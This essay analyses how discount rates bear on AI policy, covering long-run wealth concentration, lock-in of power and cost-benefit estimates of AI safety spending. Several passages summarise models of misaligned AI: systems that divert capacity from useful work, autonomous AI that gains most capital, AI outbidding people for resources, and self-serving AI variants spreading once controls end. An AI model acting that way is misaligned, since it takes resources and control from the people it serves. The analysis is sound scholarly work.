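However low the discount rate, the delay and the better transition are worth at most half a year of welfare (ten years times 5 percent). The value of better final shares has no such limit, and grows roughly tenfold each time the rate is divided by ten. So anyone who argues that a policy matters enormously because we should care about the far future has to show that it changes the final shares.

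Whether a policy permanently changes shares of wealth depends on the model. If all owners are equally patient, a single transfer of 1 percent of the world's wealth changes the shares for good. If some are more patient than others, the transfer only delays the final outcome. In the example above, where one owner gains 2 percent a year on the rest, a one-time tax that halved that owner's wealth relative to everyone else's would set them back 35 years, but they would still end up with nearly everything. Changing that outcome would take a permanent policy that closed the 2 percent gap.

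Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about actual taxes. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, slows the concentration of capital but doesn't prevent it. They think that only a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes, or a rule requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year, would limit inequality in the long run. Such a tax would require most countries to cooperate, since robot factories can move anywhere.

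In Maresca's model of a race for wealth, each household's share of AI labour depends on how rich it is on the date transformative AI arrives. One parameter determines whether households receive this labour in proportion to their wealth or the richest receive nearly all of it. A transfer made just before that date would therefore affect every later year.

Starting conditions matter less in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). The ratio of capital to output rises from about 2.9 to between 8 and 10 as machines take over the work. It converges from any starting point, so a policy that changed only the initial stock of capital would not affect the ratio in the long run. Wealth in the simulation becomes concentrated because some people persistently earn higher returns than others.

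*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a loss of AI capacity that lowers risk only temporarily. AI systems in the model divert some of their capacity from useful work, which creates a 4.88 percent chance of an economy-wide loss. Such a loss cuts AI capacity by a fifth. AI services become scarcer, so using the remaining capacity productively pays better, and the chance of another loss drops to 2.97 percent. The risk rises again as saving rebuilds AI capacity. If a regulator removed a fifth of AI capacity once, the benefit would presumably fade in the same way.

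Whether AI causes a permanent shift may depend on its role. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI that remains a tool raises inequality temporarily before it declines towards its earlier level. If autonomous AI systems come to manage the proceeds of their own work, the share of physical capital they own can approach 100 percent. Growth speeds up in that case, but people no longer benefit from it.

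### At what discount rate does prevention pay?

Few models of AI show how patient a decision-maker must be before a safety policy is worthwhile. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does so for companies. In its model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI, while a threshold for safe development advances at a fixed speed. Development has no direct cost. If the hazard is low enough, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and firms level with each other at the safety threshold won't permanently hold back together. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate all favour holding back. This discount rate is the one firms apply to their profits, so the result helps predict what companies will do but doesn't show what a government should pay for.

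In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept for much faster growth. If the planner doesn't discount the future, a future without extinction has infinite value and any future that ends has finite value, so the planner always prefers survival. This argument covers extinction, but not a change in how resources are divided among people who survive.

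For such a change we can work out the threshold directly. Imagine a policy that costs 1 percent of yearly welfare for 20 years and preserves 5 percent of yearly welfare forever, starting in year T. The break-even rate is the discount rate at which its benefits just equal its costs, and it solves

1 − e^(-20r) = 5e^(-rT).

If the benefits start in year 10, the break-even rate is about 16.5 percent. It falls to 4.3 percent if they start in year 50, and to 1.5 percent if they start in year 200.

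In this example, the policy needs a low discount rate to pass if the permanent harm begins in two centuries, but not if it begins in ten years. Nordhaus's 1994 value of 3 percent for ρ, plus Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent, gives a discount rate on welfare of 3.1 percent. At that rate, the policy easily passes if the harm begins in year 10 and still passes if it begins in year 50. With Nordhaus's later ρ of 1.5 percent, the rate is 1.6 percent, and the policy narrowly fails if the harm begins in year 200.

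These thresholds assume that the policy is certain to work. If it has only a one in ten chance of success, the expected benefit falls to 0.5 percent of yearly welfare, and the break-even rates become 2.5, 1.4 and 0.7 percent. The discount rate then matters even when the harm starts early. A government that used 3.1 percent would reject the policy for a harm only ten years away, though the low odds of success would contribute as much to that decision as the discount rate.

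### What if people can reverse it?

An entrenched order might also end. Let λ be the yearly chance that it breaks down and people recover what they lost. The harm then lasts 1/λ years on average, and a loss of one unit a year that starts in year T has a present value of

e^(-rT) / (r + λ).

Reversal reduces only the part of the discounted loss that depends on how long the loss lasts, and leaves the discount for the wait before it starts unchanged. Christiano's argument about succession is in effect about λ, the annual rate of reversal. If half of an owner's influence is lost with each 30-year generation, λ is 2.3 percent a year. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, a loss that starts in year 10 then counts today as 41 years of harm. If AI lets owners pass on their values perfectly and λ drops to zero, the same loss counts as 990 years of harm.

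Reversal changes the break-even rates in the example much less:

| Benefits start in | Harm is permanent | Harm lasts 100 years on average (λ = 1%) | Harm lasts 20 years on average (λ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 16.5% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Year 50 | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Year 200 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Raising λ, the annual rate at which entrenchment ends, from zero to 1 percent cuts the value of prevention by a sixth when the discount rate is 5 percent, and by 91 percent when it is 0.1 percent. A government that uses a high discount rate can therefore justify acting against an entrenchment that would begin soon without showing that it would last more than a few decades.

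It may also be wrong to assume that λ is constant. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If they have a 90 percent chance of staying in power through each period, they have a 48 percent chance of lasting through the first seven, which take 1,270 years. If their risk stayed at its first-decade level, that chance would be less than two in a million. An order that looks fragile at first could therefore last a very long time, and we could learn little about its later prospects from its early record.

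### Evidence that an entrenched order would last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for permanence in *AGI and lock in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past institutions decayed because people died and their successors reinterpreted the founders' wishes. An AI-run institution could store its original goals with digital error correction, keep copies in many places, and restart an unaltered version of its first AI system to settle difficult questions. Several copies could vote independently on each question, which would cancel out random drift.

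Such an institution would also have to survive attacks and natural disasters. If it began with uncontested military and economic power, it could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opponent and watch for weapons or rival institutions. Few natural disasters threaten a whole civilisation, and most of those do so by blocking sunlight for a few years, which machines with other sources of energy could survive.

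MacAskill adds that a shift in control could be permanent even if no one ruled the world. If defence is much easier than attack, several powers could each hold what they have indefinitely. Star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case the groups that were strongest or richest when settlement began could keep most of the available resources. If minds can be designed, a dictator might not need to suppress dissent, because the population could consist of beings who approve of the regime.

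People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states currently depend on human workers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Firms and governments that neglect people altogether therefore tend to fail. If AI systems replace the workers, firms and governments lose this reason not to neglect people. People might stay rich while directing a shrinking part of the economy, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

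The argument for irreversibility depends on how the economy, the state and public opinion interact. Today, voters can correct the economy through the state, and public opinion can correct the state. But companies that profit from automation could spend their growing wealth on influencing both the state and public opinion. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe this mechanism but don't estimate λ. The mechanism is a good reason to think recovery would be harder than after past upheavals, though perhaps not impossible.

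Shared false beliefs could make recovery harder still. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from each other. The group's behaviour depends on the number of agents minus one, multiplied by how much people trust AI and by how much AI relies on people. Beliefs converged on the truth when this product was 0.9, but when it was 1.1 they converged on something false in all 15 simulations. In a model like this, a small reduction in trust could prevent a permanent error, but only if it came before the group's beliefs settled.

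Mohseni uses a bargaining model to explain why trade might not protect people. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. While AI systems still depend on human workers and institutions, both sides can gain from an agreement that gives people that tenth. Once AI systems need nothing from people and don't care about them, such an agreement is possible only if people could impose losses greater than a tenth of what the AI systems could produce. Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI improves and gives reasons for thinking so, but doesn't prove it.

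The remaining protection is AI that values human welfare, but those values may not last unless people maintain them. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment survives only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned variants. Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar result from a model of natural selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Controls on which systems people deploy can establish alignment, but that alignment may erode once the controls end.

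If 20 years of controls bring only 20 years of alignment and a slow decline afterwards, the policy in the example affects only the transition, and a low discount rate adds little to its value. If the controls instead continue forever and take 1 percent of each year's welfare, the policy can still change the final shares. Its break-even discount rate is then (ln 5)/T, where the harm begins in year T. This is 16.1 percent for year 10, 3.2 percent for year 50 and 0.8 percent for year 200.

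### Reasons it might not last

Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that extremely stable institutions could be built. They assume that AI alignment has been solved and that the institution starts with overwhelming power. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never change, and that most people's values may become more alike after enough reflection.

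An AI system can store a goal perfectly and still pursue it incorrectly. One commenter on the *AGI and lock in* post imagines a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, whose AI systems accept a flawed argument for a new way of producing it. They would then pursue something else while believing they were still loyal to the original goal. A vote among copies wouldn't catch the error if they all shared the flaw. Banning risky reasoning might help, but the commenter doubts that anyone could design a filter to recognise it. A co-author of the post conceded that this is an open question for any civilisation that goes on thinking about its values, but argued that such a civilisation could still remove the other sources of instability.

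Great fortunes have also tended to disperse. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, pointed out that rich industrialists have usually spent their money in the end, often on public gifts such as libraries. Most people eventually have enough, and if returns on capital fall, they have less reason to keep investing. Imas also thinks people may go on paying extra for services that involve a human being, which would sustain wages. Trammell replied that a few exceptions could be enough, because someone who never tires of accumulating capital will save the most and own most of the wealth in the long run, unless they die or their heirs squander it. AI could remove both checks by extending lives and by managing trusts that heirs can't break. But at a gain of 2 percent a year, this kind of entrenchment takes centuries, which leaves governments plenty of time to respond.

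Whether governments will respond is a political question. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that automation would undermine those powers. Trammell and Patel give a better reply, suggesting that political power can come from the ability to cause damage as well as from being needed for production, and that this ability could stay widely spread after people stop working. They also expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work.

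Robin Hanson makes a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. This is a fair point against using "permanent" carelessly, but it makes almost no difference to anyone who discounts the future at even a low rate. At 0.1 percent a year, more than 99 percent of the value of preventing a permanent harm comes from its first 5,000 years.

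One can also deny that a lasting shift towards AI systems would be a loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds up discounted welfare with a weight between 0 and 1 on what AI systems consume. If the weight is 0, every resource that escapes human control is wasted, whereas if it is 1, the AI systems count as our successors and the transfer is an inheritance. The discount rate can't settle which weight is right. MacAskill uses a related point against people who think that only extinction has predictable long-run effects. If AI systems took over, they would probably build a civilisation, so anyone who calls a takeover bad in the long run is already judging one inhabited future to be worse than another. They can't then dismiss entrenchment on the ground that such judgements are hopeless.

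Together, the arguments make a very long entrenchment credible, but they don't show that it is likely. MacAskill's rough estimate is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future turns out to be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose a harmful order begins in year 10, with a 90 percent chance that λ is 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that the order never ends. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, preventing it is worth 141 years of the harm, three times as much as if λ were certain to be 2 percent. At 1.6 percent, preventing it is worth 27 years of the harm, only three years more than if λ were certain to be 2 percent.

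## Is AI safety spending worthwhile if future generations are ignored?

A low discount rate raises the value of preventing a permanent harm mainly by giving more weight to people not yet born. But human extinction in ten years would also kill nearly everyone alive today, and governments already pay to protect their citizens from much smaller risks of death. Some economists and philosophers have therefore asked what a government should spend on AI safety if it gives future generations no weight. The benefits would then come within a few decades, so discounting would reduce them much less.

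The calculation needs a price for reducing the risk of death, and the usual one is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from surveys and from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

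Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, on the early assumption that it would kill 0.44 percent of people. The amount Americans actually gave up implies a lower willingness to pay. In proportion, a 1 percent risk would justify losing about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. But the restrictions prevented only some of the deaths, so people may have been willing to pay more for full protection.

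### Jones's model

A representative person has an income y, spends x of it on making AI safer and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone, with probability p(x), or the danger passes and the person lives out a normal life. (Jones assumes that AI will be developed. Jones's 2024 paper and a 2026 paper by Nick Bostrom deal with whether to go ahead and how long to wait.) The person chooses x to maximise

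u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × e^(-(ρ+h)T) × V,

where V is the welfare of the person's own remaining years. The discount rate on welfare, ρ + h, is about 1 percent a year. At the best level of spending,

u'(c) = −p'(x) × e^(-(ρ+h)T) × V.

On the left is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted welfare at stake. The same condition gives the share of income to spend, s:

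s / (1 − s) = ε × p × v,

where ε is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, and v is the discounted value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an ε of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, which Jones considers cautious, the answer is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

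For the main results, Jones also specifies how risk falls as spending rises. If people spend a share s of GDP every year for T years, the risk is

p = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here p₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, T is ten years, and η is 2. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

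| Change from the baseline | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

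If spending is very effective, the budget is smaller because less money is needed. If the danger comes later, the share of GDP spent each year falls, but the total rises from 1.6 to 2 years' worth of GDP because people have longer to prepare.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from nearly its whole possible range. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

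The zeros come from cases where even the first dollar buys too little safety. Write W for willingness to pay, the most that people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. Spending is zero when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1.

In the baseline W is 0.6, so the left side is 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side would fall below 1 and Jones's model would give a budget of zero.

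### Changing the discount rate

Jones calculates W for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. Only 30 of those years remain when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Multiplying by the removable risk of 0.5 percent, dividing by yearly consumption and discounting over ten years gives about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Jones then approximates the best yearly share as

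s ≈ W − 1/(ξT),

where the last term is 20 percent. The table holds the value of life fixed and changes only the discount rate. The last column solves the full equation.

| Discount rate | Willingness to pay, share of one year's GDP | Approximate yearly spending | Yearly spending from the full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 3% | 50% | 30% | 13.6% |
| 7% | 34% | 14% | 9.5% |

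The approximation overstates the best budget because it ignores that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and that people feel the loss of a dollar more as they give up more consumption. But willingness to pay at a discount rate of 7 percent is still more than half of what it is at 1 percent. In the full equation, the baseline budget doesn't fall to zero until the discount rate reaches about 16.6 percent.

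The 7 percent row probably exaggerates the effect of discounting. Governments that use a rate that high apply it to consumption, so analysts should first raise the value of life to what people will pay once they are richer. The $10 million figure also already includes people's own discounting, because someone who pays for safety today is buying decades of life and giving the later years whatever weight they choose. If people discount those years at 7 percent, the last 30 of their 40 years will be worth $9.3 million when the danger arrives, not $7.5 million. That raises willingness to pay from 34 to 42 percent of a year's GDP.

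A more serious problem with the yearly budgets is that Jones's equation appears to weigh the whole benefit against one year of a cost that lasts for ten. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP, yet people would pay only 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. If we count all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. Most of the simulated scenarios would also have no spending. At a 1 percent risk, spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP can eliminate more than about 80 percent of the removable risk.

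Large budgets can still be justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If a 5 percent risk of extinction came at the end of the decade, the corrected calculation would justify spending 8 percent of GDP a year at a discount rate of 1 percent, 6 percent at a rate of 3 percent, and nearly 2 percent at a rate of 7 percent. The discount rate matters more here than in Jones's results because the benefits exceed the costs by less.

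### Shulman and Thornley's programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley start from a list of policies instead of an ideal budget. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they combine Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.85 percent per decade. The average American's risk of dying in one over the next ten years is then about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

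| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity measures from the 2023 federal budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Support for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The programme's total cost is $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range.

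They then discount at 7 percent, the highest rate in the federal guidance they follow. They assume that the government pays every cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious inputs (a cut of 0.5 points, an $11.8 million value of life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

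Using their cautious figures, we calculate that the programme would break even at a discount rate of 12.3 percent a year, or 9.8 percent if only Americans now alive are counted. At the official rate of 7 percent, it would cost more than its benefits are worth if it cut the risk by less than 0.062 percentage points. Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent raises the benefit by less than half, whereas raising the assumed risk reduction from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies it by five.

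A cost-benefit test should also apply to each part of a programme separately, since the benefits of a good biosecurity plan could otherwise make a useless AI plan look worthwhile. The AI part costs at most $10 billion. With a 7 percent discount rate and a value of $7 million per life, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is roughly 0.15 percent of the risk that Ord's estimate implies for AI over the decade.

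Smaller countries would find the spending harder to justify if they acted alone. A country with a fifth of the American population that valued each life at a fifth as much would gain only a twenty-fifth of the American benefit from the same reduction in risk. For the same $10 billion to be worthwhile, it would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 2,600. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the costs of measures that protect all of them.

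### Why governments need not accept longtermism

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they argue that governments shouldn't base catastrophe policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. That premise could justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in extinction risk. A government that cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies would soon lose voters' support. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

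They also think that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by longtermism. Many of the best ways to save future generations also save people alive today, and once those are in place, further measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point of risk, and so would a detection network that halved the second. But if the network already existed, safer laboratories would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

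The policies differ most over what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which help the far future but do little for people alive now. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. They think extensive refuges could be built for $1.65 billion a year, the amount raised if each American were willing to give $5 a year.

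I find their case for starting with ordinary cost-benefit analysis persuasive, because it needs no agreement about ρ.

It's less clear that safety spending that ignores future generations would reduce existential risk by almost as much as spending that counts them. That depends on whether cheap measures would remove most of the danger, which is plausible for laboratory accidents but harder to judge for AI.

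### How far does money reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk by imagining many worlds that match our present evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies what the estimate means but is little evidence for it. Their $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of a year's American GDP, and in Jones's baseline, spending the first 1.3 percent removes less than 0.005 percentage points of risk, about a twentieth as much. This difference affects the answer far more than any choice between discount rates of 1 and 7 percent.

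Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that "investment in safety" is as well defined as the response to Covid. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast companies develop it, so their cost includes delayed benefits as well as research salaries. Lashkari adds that people will learn about the danger as AI develops, whereas Jones's model has a single decision at the start. Such learning could favour waiting, or early research into where later money should go.

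A newer model, from Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), divides an AI company's computing power, rather than money, among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, and the company moves the computing power used for those services into safety research, much of it early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous version. These figures come from judgements about risk that Gan built into the scenario, so a government can't use them to determine whether safety research works that well.

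The size of the risk is also disputed. Lashkari lists ways surveys of AI researchers may mislead, including question framing and overconfidence. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the value of a statistical life to much lower figures from a forecasting tournament. On those older forecasts, extinction caused by AI would kill 400 Americans in expectation by 2030, 100,000 by 2050 and 1.5 million by 2100. A 1 percent risk within a decade, as in Jones's baseline, implies 3.3 million expected American deaths. If most of the danger comes late in the century, the discount rate again matters a great deal, even for a government that counts only deaths.

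### Do prices for small risks apply when everyone could die?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* calls it a "local measure" and predicts that people would pay much more to avoid certain or very likely death. But they can't pay more than they have, so the price can't stay at $10 million per expected death as the risk grows. This is a small problem for Shulman and Thornley, whose programme lowers each person's risk by 0.055 percentage points. It is a larger problem for Jones, although Jones's full equation accounts for consumption becoming harder to give up as people give up more of it.

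The forum post *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric* also complains that agencies use the figure only in particular circumstances and apply it inconsistently, which is a good reason to test a range of values. At a 7 percent discount rate, Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test if a life is valued at $4.3 million or more, a threshold well below the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range.

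Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone who pays for a safer car is protecting their own life, but in an extinction they would also lose their children, their country and everything they hoped would outlast them. Adding up what people pay to protect their own lives probably understates what they would pay to prevent extinction. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh conceded that economists' tools suit small changes and risks that can be priced, but argued that giving up cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way of thinking about the size of the loss.

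Other economists have also estimated that avoiding mass death is worth large sums. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, found that people would give up 10 percent or more of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics also damage the economy. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner would give up 10 percent or more of consumption each year to avoid existential risk from AI, even when the risk is about 1 percent.

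### Could anyone spend that much?

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford. *DT Next's Future-proofing* reports an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. If that spending doubled every year, it would take more than 11 years to reach $310 billion, longer than the decade in Jones's baseline. The supply of capable researchers is limited, and a sudden surge in funding would probably pay for a lot of poor work.

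This objection works against a budget of 8 or 16 percent of GDP, but not against one much larger than today's. Shulman and Thornley's AI programme would cost about $1 billion a year, ten times the 2024 figure. In later slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. Safety measures also don't have to be research grants. A government could delay a dangerous AI system without hiring anyone, and the cost would be lost output, as most of the cost of Covid was. It could also spend large sums on computing power, though it is uncertain whether that would produce useful safety research.

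### What a count of present lives leaves out

If ρ is low, most of the loss from extinction would fall on people not yet born. Suppose everyone alive has 40 years left, the population stays constant and h is 0.1 percent. If extinction happened today, people now alive would bear 4 percent of the discounted welfare loss at a ρ of zero, 47 percent at 1.5 percent and 71 percent at 3 percent. A government that ignores future generations therefore leaves out nearly all of the loss if its ρ is zero, but much less if its ρ is high.

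The date of the harm matters even more. Almost nobody alive today will be alive in 100 years, so a method that counts only present people gives almost no weight to an extinction in year 100 or an entrenchment that begins in year 200. Lowering the official discount rate, even to zero, would not change this, because the method leaves out nearly everyone who would suffer these losses.

Losses that kill no one are left out for a different reason, because the value of a statistical life does not cover them, however soon they begin. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work. These could still do great harm to people alive today. Suppose an entrenched concentration of power would reduce everyone's welfare by 5 percent from year 10 onwards, and Americans regard this as equal to losing 5 percent of their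 remaining lives. At Jones's value of $7.5 million for those remaining years, reducing the chance of this by one percentage point would be worth $3,750 per person before discounting, or about $630 billion for the whole country after discounting at 7 percent, but an analyst who counted only deaths would record no benefit.

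## Does a lower discount rate favour caution or speed?

A government that slows or refuses advanced AI gives up its possible benefits, which might include much faster growth and cures for most diseases. Some of those benefits could last as long as the harms described so far, so a lower discount rate gives more weight to both. Which gains more weight depends on how long each lasts, and on whether the alternative to launching AI now is to launch it later or never.

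### A gamble in which the discount rate cancels

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a yearly chance h of killing everyone. (The journal version appeared in 2024.) The only decision is how many years, T, to run it. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors enjoy their higher consumption forever. If consumption starts at c₀, each person's expected welfare is

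e^(-hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

Running the AI for longer lowers the first term and raises the second. The discount rate on welfare, ρ, only divides the product, so the best running time, T, is the same whether ρ is 0.1 percent or 5 percent. The survivors' gain and the loss from extinction both begin immediately and never end, so discounting shrinks them by the same proportion.

Society should keep the AI running until

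h × v = g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer. If h is 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on η, which governs how fast extra consumption loses its value:

| η | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
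|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If h is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on at any of these values of η, because g/h falls to 5 and v is already higher than that. But people on low incomes have more to gain. Someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 if η is 2, and would run the AI for a while even at the higher risk.

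If society can wait to launch AI, the discount rate affects how much extinction risk is worth accepting. Suppose AI would raise everyone's welfare by a fifth forever, and 20 more years of research would make it perfectly safe. If the choice is now or never, launching is worthwhile up to a 16.7 percent risk of extinction, whatever the discount rate. If society can wait, launching now gains only 20 extra years of the benefit but still risks losing the whole future. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 7.5 percent at a 3 percent discount rate on welfare to 3 percent at a 1 percent rate and 0.3 percent at a 0.1 percent rate.

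### Faster growth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, growth takes time, people are born and die, and AI carries a one-off risk of extinction when society adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so births make later years count for more and deaths make them count for less. The effective discount rate on total welfare is ρ plus the death rate minus the birth rate, which is 2 percent in the baseline.

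Suppose that AI, if it goes well, makes consumption infinite overnight. With an η of 2, the planner would accept at most a 7.1 percent risk of extinction to get it. Infinite consumption adds so little because welfare has a ceiling when η is above 1, and in this example people already enjoy six-sevenths of the maximum. Ordinary growth would halve the remaining gap every 35 years, so most of AI's advantage is temporary. Lowering the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent therefore cuts the acceptable risk to 3.1 percent, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the rate does.

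Longer lives reverse this result. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk rises to 30 percent in the baseline and 91 percent with the lower value of ρ. In the lower-ρ case, halving the death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, so a future with constant welfare is worth 2,000 years of that welfare instead of 182. A one-in-eleven chance of the future with longer lives is then as good as the certainty of the future without them, which is why a 91 percent risk is acceptable.

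The 91 percent depends on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once people live longer. Jones also considers a world in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone has the same fixed lifespan. Doubling that lifespan doubles the population, which then stops growing. In this case, a planner who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50 percent risk. If everyone alive today gets the extra century, the limit is 39 percent at a discount rate on welfare of 1 percent and 24 percent at 3 percent. A lower rate still favours taking the gamble, because the population needs a century to reach its new size.

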